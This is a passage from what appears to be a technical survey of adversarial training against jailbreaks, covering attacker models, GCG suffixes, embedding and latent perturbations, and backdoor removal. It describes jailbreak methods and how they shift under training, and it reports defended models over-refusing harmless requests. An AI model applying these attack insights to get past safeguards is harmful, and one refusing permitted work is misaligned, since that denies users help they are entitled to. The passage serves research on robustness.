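All of these guarantees are about the optimum. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) considers models that fall short of it. Within its Behavior Expectation Bounds framework, the paper proves that if a model has any nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, there are prompts that elicit it, and the probability of success rises with the length of the prompt. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it is therefore not safe against adversarial prompts.

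This does not contradict the equilibrium theorems. At an exact subgame perfect equilibrium, unsafe responses have probability zero on every prompt, so even a long prompt cannot elicit one. But no ordinary language model meets this condition, because its final layer gives every possible token a nonzero probability. A KL penalty, as in AdvGame, also keeps the probabilities of unsafe responses above zero at the optimum.

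A toy calculation shows how the two results fit together. Suppose a model, before safety training, writes as if it were one of two authors, a well-behaved one or, with a probability of one in a million, a malicious one. Suppose also that each token of a crafted prompt is twice as likely to appear in the malicious author's text, and that the model updates its guess about the author accordingly. Twenty tokens multiply the odds by $2^{20}$, or about a million, and make the two authors equally likely. Now train this model to the KL-regularised optimum, with a harmful response scoring one point below a refusal. On every prompt, training divides the odds of a harmful response by $e^{1/\beta}$. To get back to even odds, an attacker needs

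$$n=\frac{\ln(10^6)+1/\beta}{\ln 2}$$

tokens. That is about 35 for $\beta=0.1$, and about 165 for $\beta=0.01$, the setting that Liu and colleagues used. Perfect training against a perfect judge has made the attack longer without making it impossible.

The toy model assumes that the evidence for the malicious author can grow without limit. In a real model, the odds of that author may level off however long the prompt gets, and a small enough $\beta$ would then keep harmful responses rare on every prompt. *Fundamental Limitations* presents the jailbreaks of early ChatGPT, many of which had the model play a malicious persona, as a large-scale demonstration of its theorem. The jailbreaks are consistent with the theorem, but *Jailbroken* explains them by conflicting objectives and gaps in the training data, without a general impossibility. The theorem also addresses only whether such prompts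 exist, not how hard they are to find, and making them hard to find may be the most that adversarial training can achieve.

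## Experiments with alternating rounds of attack and retraining

The oldest way to train a model against an adversary is to collect inputs that make the model fail, retrain it on them, and repeat the process on the retrained model. One side stays frozen while the other changes. Most of the experiments below date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are long out of date. Researchers have since moved towards reinforcement learning that updates the attacker and defender in the same run, as Self-RedTeam does, although MAGIC still trains one at a time. The older experiments remain useful because every round produces a frozen attacker and a frozen defender, which makes it easier to see what each round changed.

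### A language model as the attacker

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) built the attacking half of the loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot based on DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also wrote the test questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Given only a one-line instruction to list questions, and no additional training, Gopher wrote half a million of them, and 3.7% drew an offensive reply. This method found more than 18,000 failures without a manual search.

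The researchers then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, using the offensiveness of the chatbot's reply as the reward. With a weak KL penalty, over 40% of the attacker's questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked so well. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries.

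Perez and colleagues suggested several ways to retrain the chatbot but left retraining for future work. One was to train both models jointly, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network learns to produce fakes and another learns to spot them. They thought this "may greatly increase the robustness" of the chatbot.

### Robustness in minutes of human effort

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) alternated rounds of attack and retraining, mostly with human attackers. Their system had to continue a story without injuring any characters. A language model wrote the continuations and a classifier rejected any it scored as injurious, so the system failed when the classifier let an injury through.

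The classifier went through three rounds of attack:

1. Contractors wrote examples by hand that fooled it, which gave 1,492 for training.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten examples, which gave another 12,514.
3. Contractors used an editing tool that highlighted influential words and suggested substitutes, which gave 4,904 more.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed ordinary examples to keep the total at 166,210, so a later classifier could not do better just by having more data.

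Contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. This improvement didn't show up in an ordinary test on 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 of them injurious, where every version of the classifier missed two or three injuries. Adversarial training also didn't raise the share of harmless snippets the classifier rejected, which was about a quarter for both the original and final versions.

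Time per success measures how much effort an attack takes, which an attack success rate does not. Here that time roughly doubled, which is not much protection against anyone with half an hour to spare. It also depends on who is attacking. Ziegler and colleagues produced more blatant failures than their contractors had, partly by using different strategies. They also tried to train a language model to attack, without success.

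### MART: automating both sides

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) automated the attack and the retraining. The attacking model and the target model both began as copies of Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers supplied about 2,400 handwritten adversarial prompts and used roughly 1,700 of them for training.

In each round, the attacker reads prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones. The defender answers them, and two existing reward models score the answers for safety and helpfulness. If an answer scores low on safety, the prompt that drew it becomes training data for the attacker, paired with the older prompt it came from. If an answer scores well on both measures, it becomes training data for the defender. The attacker and defender both learn by supervised fine-tuning on these examples, without reinforcement learning.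 Without the helpfulness threshold, the defender would learn from many flat refusals, which tend to score high on safety but low on helpfulness.

The share of responses that the safety reward model scored as violations fell in every round on two fixed tests, SafeEval and Anthropic Harmless. SafeEval consists of held-out prompts from the same handwritten collection, and Anthropic Harmless is a public set.

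| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The last row shows how well the attacker did against the defender. In round 2 the attacker did slightly better than before, even though the defender had improved on both fixed tests, but after that the attacker fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of attacks were succeeding, too few to provide enough training data. This attacker's low success rate is far from enough to show that the defender was safe.

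The headline result is an 84.7% fall in violations on SafeEval, as judged by the same reward model that had selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller improvement, with the violation rate falling from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model seems to undercount the failures of fairly safe models in general and overcount those of unsafe ones, which would exaggerate any improvement even if the defender had not learned to exploit it. For example, it gave ChatGPT a violation rate of 2.9% where people gave it 5.7%, although ChatGPT had never trained against that reward model. Helpfulness on the researchers' own test prompts fell by 3–4% between the first and last rounds.

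### Game-theoretical Preference Optimization

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for both players. Their method, Game-theoretical Preference Optimization (GPO), has the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big].$$

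The attacker $\mu$ writes a prompt $x$, and the defender $\pi$ writes a response $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is safe. $R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)$ is higher the more the prompt differs from the attacker's earlier prompts. The attacker minimises the whole expression, which favours novel prompts and prompts that elicit unsafe responses. The defender cannot affect $R_{\mathrm{div}}$, so its training favours only safe responses.

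Without the diversity term, the attacker collapses to a single prompt. Let $V(x)$ be the defender's average reward on prompt $x$. The attacker is trained to minimize the average of $V$ over its prompts, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. The best strategy is therefore to send the prompt with the lowest $V$ every time.

GPO has a KL penalty, but it only slows the collapse, because it ties the attacker to its version from the previous round instead of to its starting point. With a penalty of weight $\eta$, the ideal update against an unchanging defender is

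$$\mu_t(x)\propto\mu_{t-1}(x)\,e^{-V(x)/\eta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu_T(x)\propto\mu_0(x)\,e^{-TV(x)/\eta}.$$

If two prompts start out equally likely, with $V=0.2$ and $V=0.3$, and $\eta=1$, the attacker chooses the more damaging one 2.7 times as often as the other after 10 rounds, and about 22,000 times as often after 100. Zheng and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the game in which the attacker also earns $\gamma$ times the entropy of its prompt distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. Its best strategy is then $\mu(x)\propto e^{-V(x)/\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the same two prompts get 73% and 27% of the attempts, however long training lasts.

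The experiments use text similarity in place of entropy. One half of $R_{\mathrm{div}}$ penalises runs of one to five words that also appear in earlier prompts. The other half penalises similarity of meaning, measured by comparing sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a sentence is about). Without the second half, an attacker could satisfy the first by endlessly rewording one idea. In the paper's example of the collapse, an attacker trained without the diversity reward rewrote a question about LSD and another about explosives as almost the same question about disposing of a body.

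**Order of updates and convergence.** In the experiments, the defender trains first for 200 steps, then the attacker trains for 400, and they keep alternating. The formal algorithm differs slightly in that each player responds to the other's version from the previous round. For an idealised form of that algorithm, Zheng and colleagues prove that the distance from a Nash equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

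The theorem guarantees little about the trained models. It applies to the average of the players from all rounds, but the experiments keep the last defender. It also assumes that each player finds its exact optimum in every round, and its bound grows with the logarithm of the number of possible prompts. For prompts of 50 tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker's part of the bound alone would take about 100,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

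**Models and baselines.** All trained models started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The attacker first learned to paraphrase harmful prompts by training on about 20,000 examples that the researchers made with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They compared GPO, with and without the diversity reward, against the fine-tuned starting model (SFT), a baseline that used the initial attacker to paraphrase prompts, and ordinary RLHF with the same total number of training steps. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful prompts and on a set of jailbreaks from Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark. The test jailbreaks came from different attack methods than the training ones.

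| Defender | Anthropic red-team prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Salad-Bench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Paraphrase | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 20.8% |
| RLHF | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% | 16.7% |
| GPO | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% | 15.4% |
| GPO with diversity | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% | 10.4% |

Most of the gain over RLHF came with the diversity reward. Plain GPO beat RLHF by at most about two percentage points, and differences that small could be due to chance with 2,000 prompts in the first set, 700 in the second and 360 in the third. With the diversity reward, GPO's rate was less than half of RLHF's on the first two sets and more than a third lower on the other two.

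This suggests that varied attacks matter more than an adaptive attacker, but the experiment isn't conclusive. A cleaner comparison would train a defender by RLHF on varied prompts from a frozen attacker. The paraphrase baseline sounds similar, but its scores are so close to SFT's that it probably involved no reinforcement learning.

All four are fixed tests, and the judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier that the paper also describes as a common source of the training reward. The researchers did not test helpfulness or over-refusal, a serious gap because the training reward measured only safety.

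### Alternating designs in 2025

In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) alternated between training an attacker and retraining a safety filter called DuoGuard. DuoGuard, the defender, is a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The attacker rewrote labelled examples, in several languages, to make the classifier get them wrong. In each round, the researchers used DPO to train the attacker to prefer rewrites that fooled the classifier over those that did not, then added the misclassified rewrites to the dataset and retrained the classifier from scratch.

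In the idealised game, the attacker's best strategy is

$$p(\tilde x\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde x\mid x,c)\;q(c\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\beta},$$

where $\tilde x$ is the rewrite of example $x$, $c$ is the correct label, and $q(c\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that label. With $\beta=1$, a rewrite on which the classifier gives the correct label a 10% chance gets five times the boost of one on which it gives 50%. Unlike GPO's attacker, this one stays tied to a fixed reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so repeated rounds do not push it onto a single output. Deng and colleagues prove that the ideal updates converge to a Nash equilibrium if $\beta$ is chosen appropriately.

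The method also assumes that a rewrite keeps the label of the original. If the attacker turns a harmful example into a harmless one, a classifier that correctly labels it safe is marked wrong. The attacker is then rewarded for producing mislabeled data, and the classifier trains on it. To limit such problems, Deng and colleagues filter the generated data and have the generator judge its own output.

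DuoGuard reports that its 0.5-billion-parameter classifier beat filters of similar size by more than 20% and larger ones by about 10% in average F1 across six benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of texts it flags that are actually harmful. The rival filters came from other developers and had different training data, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the adversarial game. A better filter also does not make the assistant itself more robust, because the assistant is unchanged.

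Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained an assistant against a much stronger attacker. GPT-4o first extracted attack strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, applied these strategies and revised them after examining why its attempts failed. Its initial target was RR, an open model that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. Training alternated between attacker and defender over two rounds. The attacker made up to five passes through 4,000 harmful goals, stopping early if it succeeded on 95% of them, and fine-tuned on its successes along the way. The defender then learned to refuse the prompts that had worked, with 20,000 ordinary conversations mixed in to preserve its helpfulness.

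After its first round of training, the attacker succeeded on 73% of goals against RR and on 57% against LAT, a second hardened model that it had not trained against. The updated defender eventually reduced the attacker's success rate to 7% of goals. The attacker had eight attempts at each goal, so if the attempts were independent, 73% would correspond to about 15% per attempt, and 7% to about 1%. The researchers added XSTest to the defender's training data to prevent over-refusal, so XSTest is no longer a fair test of over-refusal in this model.

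The kinds of attacks that succeeded also changed. Fictional scenarios and role-play were the largest category in the first round, making up about a quarter of successful attacks, but fell below 5% in the second. Abstract technical language and indirect questions replaced them. *MTSA* (2025) extends multi-round training to conversations with several turns and uses MART as one of its baselines.

### Overfitting to an old opponent

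There are two common complaints about alternation. One is that an attacker trained against a frozen defender learns tricks that may stop working as soon as the defender changes. The other is that the defender learns to resist the latest attacks but not others, and may lose its resistance to earlier ones. Liu and colleagues motivated Self-RedTeam by arguing that attackers overfit to obsolete defences while defenders lag behind new threats. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker that can reliably beat a fixed model has little incentive to explore. The experiments partly support both complaints.

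Ge and colleagues found that GCG strings drew the most harmful responses of any method in the first round, but lost their effectiveness after one round of retraining. This shows that a fixed attack can go out of date quickly, although GCG's gibberish is unusually easy for a defender to detect. Zheng and colleagues compared attackers trained against fixed and changing defenders more directly, by using them to rewrite harmful prompts and testing the results on three other models. With prompts from the Anthropic set, the attacker trained against a fixed defender succeeded 38% of the time, and the one trained against a changing defender 45%. With prompts from ToxicChat, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 34%. The diversity reward made both attackers' prompts more varied, but it made only those of the attacker trained against a changing defender more effective.

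There is good evidence that defenders trained on a narrow set of attacks gain only narrow protection. Retraining on GCG attacks brought only modest gains on the natural-language prompts of SafeEval, and GPO's defender did much worse when the attacker lacked a diversity reward. The evidence that defenders forget how to resist earlier attacks is weaker. MART fine-tuned its defender on the latest round's prompts alone, and violations still fell in every round on both fixed tests. Some types of attack may have become more effective without this showing in the average, but the defender did not become more vulnerable overall.

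Ziegler and colleagues tested for forgetting most directly, by running each classifier on the attacks that contractors had made against the others. The final classifier resisted most attacks aimed at earlier versions. Attacks aimed at it worked almost as well on the earlier versions, so retraining had not created most of the final classifier's remaining weaknesses. But each classifier had trained on all the attacks collected up to that point, which protects against forgetting. DuoGuard also keeps its old data, and Wang and colleagues restart from the original defender in each round to reduce forgetting. Forgetting would be more likely in MART's models, but nobody has run the same cross-test on them. Ge and colleagues report each attacker's success only against the defender of its own round.

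## Experiments where an optimiser, not a model, is the adversary

Most of the attackers in the alternating experiments were language models, which tend to find only the attacks they are likely to write. A numerical search can find others. It starts from a harmful response written in advance and changes the input step by step to make the defender more likely to give that response. This is close to the inner maximum in Mądry and colleagues' formula, and it needs no second language model and no judge during training. However, the search targets particular responses, whereas a judge can recognise harm in any wording.

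The main experiments date from 2024 and used assistants with at most 8 billion parameters. Newer models have long since replaced those assistants, so the numbers below are of historical interest, but later work still builds on the methods.

### Searching for tokens: R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues built their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), around GCG. Running GCG from scratch for every training example would have taken far too long, so they kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. Each prompt $x_i$ comes with a harmful target string $t_i$. A training step has three parts:

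1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each, to make $t_i$ more probable under the current model.
3. Update the model to reduce the loss

$$-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big)\;-\;\log f_\theta(t_{\mathrm{refusal}}\mid x_i)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}.$$

Here $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers $x$ with $t$. The "away" term makes the harmful target less likely, the "toward" term makes a fixed refusal more likely, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. Every 50 steps, the method resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. A prompt that was never reset during the 500 training steps would get about 110 GCG steps in total, five at a time.

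Training took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics processors and started from the base version of Mistral 7B. GCG then succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version, which were among the most robust open models at the time. Zephyr 7B is the natural baseline because it has the same base model and similar conversational training but no R2D2. The R2D2 model was more robust than Zephyr to every attack, but the improvement was smaller for PAIR and TAP, which don't resemble GCG. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack.

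### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and everything after that is continuous. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the attacker change these numbers directly. For a prompt with token embeddings $E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)$, the attacked input is

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

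The attacker takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbation $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $\hat y$ most likely. The bound $\epsilon$ on the size of $\delta$ was between 5% and 30% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, so a user could never type them.

Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

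$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{utility}},$$

where $y$ is a fixed refusal and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{utility}}$ is the loss on ordinary conversations. The paper also gives each term a weight. The away term differs from R2D2's in an important way. Let $p$ be the probability of the harmful answer. The slope of R2D2's term with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, which is only about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, so it fades as the harmful answer becomes rare. CAT's term has a slope of 1 however small $p$ gets. In early runs it took over the training and produced models that stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues all but switch it off past a cutoff.

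Their second method, CAPO, is closer to preference training. It uses a variant of DPO called identity preference optimisation (IPO), and minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\mathrm{ref}}(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, this loss is lowest when the odds of refusing under attack are $e^2$, or about 7, times the original model's odds without an attack. Raising the odds further increases the loss, so CAPO can omit the ordinary conversations.

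The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 40 HarmBench behaviours before and after training. The last column shows the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 40 phrased as blunt commands like "Tell me a story".

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
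| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |
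| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 75% → 0% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 60% | 100% → 42.5% |

Training on perturbed inputs that don't correspond to any text therefore helped against attacks made of real text. The perturbations seem to be responsible, because fine-tuning Gemma with the same IPO loss but without them lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points. However, PAIR's natural-language attacks succeeded as often as before against the CAT version of Phi-3-mini and nearly as often against the CAT version of Mistral. With only 40 behaviours tested, a measured success rate of zero is also compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

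R2D2 looks worse in Xhonneux and colleagues' results than in its own paper. PAIR succeeded against it 60% of the time according to their table, but 40% according to their text, and R2D2 refused more than half of the harmless commands. They attribute the discrepancy with R2D2's own paper to how people usually measure usefulness. Standard knowledge tests such as MMLU leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, so a model can score well on them and still refuse the same questions in a conversation. R2D2 had also learned to base its refusals partly on phrasing, so it tended to refuse blunt commands and answer polite requests, even some harmful ones. Politely reworded harmful requests succeeded against it 12.5% of the time, while GCG never succeeded.

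Xhonneux and colleagues count 20 passes through the network for one of their attacks, against 2,570 for one of R2D2's. They put whole training runs at 234,000 passes for CAT, 553,000 for CAPO and 166 million for R2D2, about 299 times CAPO's total. That ratio probably overstates the saving, because it assumes that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps with 32 attacked prompts each. They took those settings from R2D2's code repository, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with eight prompts each. With the smaller numbers, the same formula gives roughly 10 million passes for R2D2, still about 19 times CAPO's total.

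Swapping one token for another usually moves its embedding much further than $\epsilon$, so even perfect robustness to the small perturbations used in training would not guarantee robustness to token swaps. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but the p-value they give, 0.0075, fits a sample of only four models. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of how robustness to embedding perturbations could carry over to token attacks. For a simplified transformer, the paper proves a bound on the error under token attacks that shrinks as the radius of the embedding perturbations in training grows. The simplified model has linear attention and learns tasks from examples in its prompt, so the proof helps explain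 the transfer but does not establish it for real assistants.

*MixAT* (2025) addresses the uneven protection by combining embedding perturbations with attacks made of real tokens. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT and CAPO. Work to reduce the computation needed continues in papers such as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026).

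### Perturbing the hidden layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) moved the attack deeper into the network in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attacker changes the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and updates. The hope is that later layers represent ideas more than wording, so one perturbation can stand in for many differently phrased prompts.

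Earlier versions of LAT only pushed the model away from the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues' version is targeted, meaning that it steers the model towards a particular harmful answer $r$ and away from a refusal $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attack}}=-\log P(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

The defender then minimises the same expression with $r$ and $c$ exchanged and the perturbation still applied. A further term, computed without any perturbation, helps preserve ordinary behaviour. For Llama 3 8B, this term was a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original ones. The attacker perturbs four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the prompt's token positions.

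The jailbreak experiments combined LAT with the embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues. The results for Llama 3 8B are below, alongside those for plain refusal training, which used the same kind of loss without perturbations.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the reply) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
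| AutoPrompt (an older token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG plus a long run of example exchanges | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Much of the improvement came from refusal training alone, which cut GCG's success from 19.7% to 3.9%. The perturbations helped most against PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model slightly more vulnerable. These results don't show how much the hidden layers contributed compared with the embeddings. MMLU accuracy also fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the judge overcounted successful attacks, but they still found jailbreaks by hand.

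In the experiments on Llama 2, the combined method took nine times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore took more than 700 times as many passes as the combined method. But counting passes ignores how many a graphics processor can run in parallel. R2D2 used about 36 times as many processor hours as the combined method.

LAT also helped remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger phrase sets off. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors through RLHF, and retrained them without using the triggers. DPO alone did little. In one model, the average reward for responses to triggered prompts was −12.9 before retraining, −8.7 after DPO, and +2.7 after DPO with latent perturbations. This is perhaps the best evidence for attacking the hidden layers, since the method did not require finding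 the input that caused the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their results do not confirm that LAT removes the responsible parts of the network.

### Over-refusal and the comparison with Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues compared their self-play method, Self-RedTeam, with LAT on two newer models, and the results were much less favourable to LAT. LAT nearly eliminated harmful responses, but it also eliminated many harmless ones. The share of XSTest's safe prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and for Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. The versions trained with Self-RedTeam answered 94.8% and 96.4%, respectively. Because Llama 3.1 refused nearly all safe prompts after LAT, its safety score is almost no evidence of robustness.

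This is hard to reconcile with the 99.8% compliance that Sheshadri and colleagues measured on Llama 3. Their test was probably easier. They used harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones, and they detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so gibberish or an unusually worded refusal would have counted as compliance. Still, the choice of test doesn't seem enough to explain a gap between 99.8% and 0.4%. More likely, the two groups tested models that had been trained quite differently.

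Liu and colleagues call their baseline LLM-LAT, the name under which Sheshadri and colleagues published models. But the jailbreak experiments in the LAT paper used Llama 2 and the original Llama 3, so the baselines on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 must be either additional released checkpoints or new runs of the method, and both have problems.

A released checkpoint is a fair baseline for anyone deciding whether to download it, but a weak one for judging the method, because its settings reflect one choice about how much usefulness to give up for robustness. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their demonstration model as designed to beat baselines with a single technique, not as a finished product. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with different values of $\epsilon$ and $\beta$, the results ranged from robust models with no usefulness to models slightly more useful, and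 less robust, than the original. Training a new model would avoid this problem only with careful tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a suitable perturbation size in every experiment, and found that the dataset and the choice of layers also mattered.

The training data also differed. Half of Self-RedTeam's seed prompts are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the kind of request XSTest uses to test for over-refusal. The LAT paper used ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness. Some of Self-RedTeam's advantage may come from its data rather than from self-play. A better comparison would train LAT on the same borderline prompts, try several perturbation sizes, and compare attack success rates between models that answer the same number of safe prompts.

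The comparison is good evidence that LAT can fail badly on a new model, but weaker evidence that such failure is inevitable. R2D2 and the CAT version of Phi-3-mini also over-refused in earlier tests, so over-refusal is clearly not just an artefact of this baseline. LAT also does not reliably stop a stronger attacker, such as the one in Wang and colleagues' lifelong-alignment experiments.

### Larger models and more compute

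Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked whether larger models gain more from adversarial training, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra compute. They worked mostly with classifiers, such as those that detect spam or judge which of two responses is less harmful. Failure can then be measured unambiguously as the share of correct classifications that an attack flips. The models came from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

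Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG flipped nearly all of the smallest Pythia model's answers but under 20% of the largest model's. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. Mazeika and colleagues had also found no link between size and robustness to jailbreaks within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues did find that robustness improved steadily with size in one test of harmful requests on Qwen2.5 chat models, which already had safety training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the compute an attack needs, finds that the benefit of size in Qwen2.5 depends on the type of attack.

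In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and retrained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each round took more. Larger models that started out more robust kept their advantage but did not increase it.

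To compare attack with defence, the researchers measured how much compute GCG needed to reach a 2% success rate on the spam task, as they gave the defender more training. On logarithmic axes the results form roughly a straight line, so that

$$\text{attack compute}\;\propto\;(\text{defence compute})^{s}.$$

If the slope $s$ were 1, doubling the defender's compute would double the compute an attacker needs. The measured slope was below 1 for every model size. At a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would increase the compute an attacker needs by only about 40%, so an attacker who also doubled its compute would more than offset the added defence.

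Defence may still be worthwhile. A defender trains the model once, while the GCG attack in this study had to run separately for each input. The lines also shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates a long way from small spam classifiers and one type of attack. They also note that using training attacks that need less compute, such as those on embeddings or hidden layers, could improve the defender's slope.

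### Short attack strings and long ones

Longer attack strings give an attacker more freedom and take more computation to search for in training, but training on shorter strings may help protect against them. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* credits Fu and colleagues (2025) with theoretical and experimental evidence that a defender can resist adversarial suffixes (strings added to the end of a prompt) of length $M$ by training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. Resisting suffixes 100 times as long would then require training suffixes only 10 times as long.

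The result describes how the lengths scale, so we can't use it alone to predict which lengths a particular model will withstand. It also covers only one way of making an attack harder. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against suffixes and then moved the adversarial string to 90% of the way through the prompt, larger models kept most of their robustness. When they moved it to the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected.

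## Experiments where one model plays attacker and defender

Unlike in alternating training, every update in self-play changes both roles, so neither trains against an outdated opponent. Self-play also needs no memory for a second model. The main example is Self-RedTeam, the method behind the zero-sum safety theorem. Liu and colleagues first released the method in June 2025.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

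Training starts from 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each group and the rest go straight to the defender, so the defender sees plain and rewritten prompts of both kinds in equal numbers. A round with a rewritten prompt has four steps:

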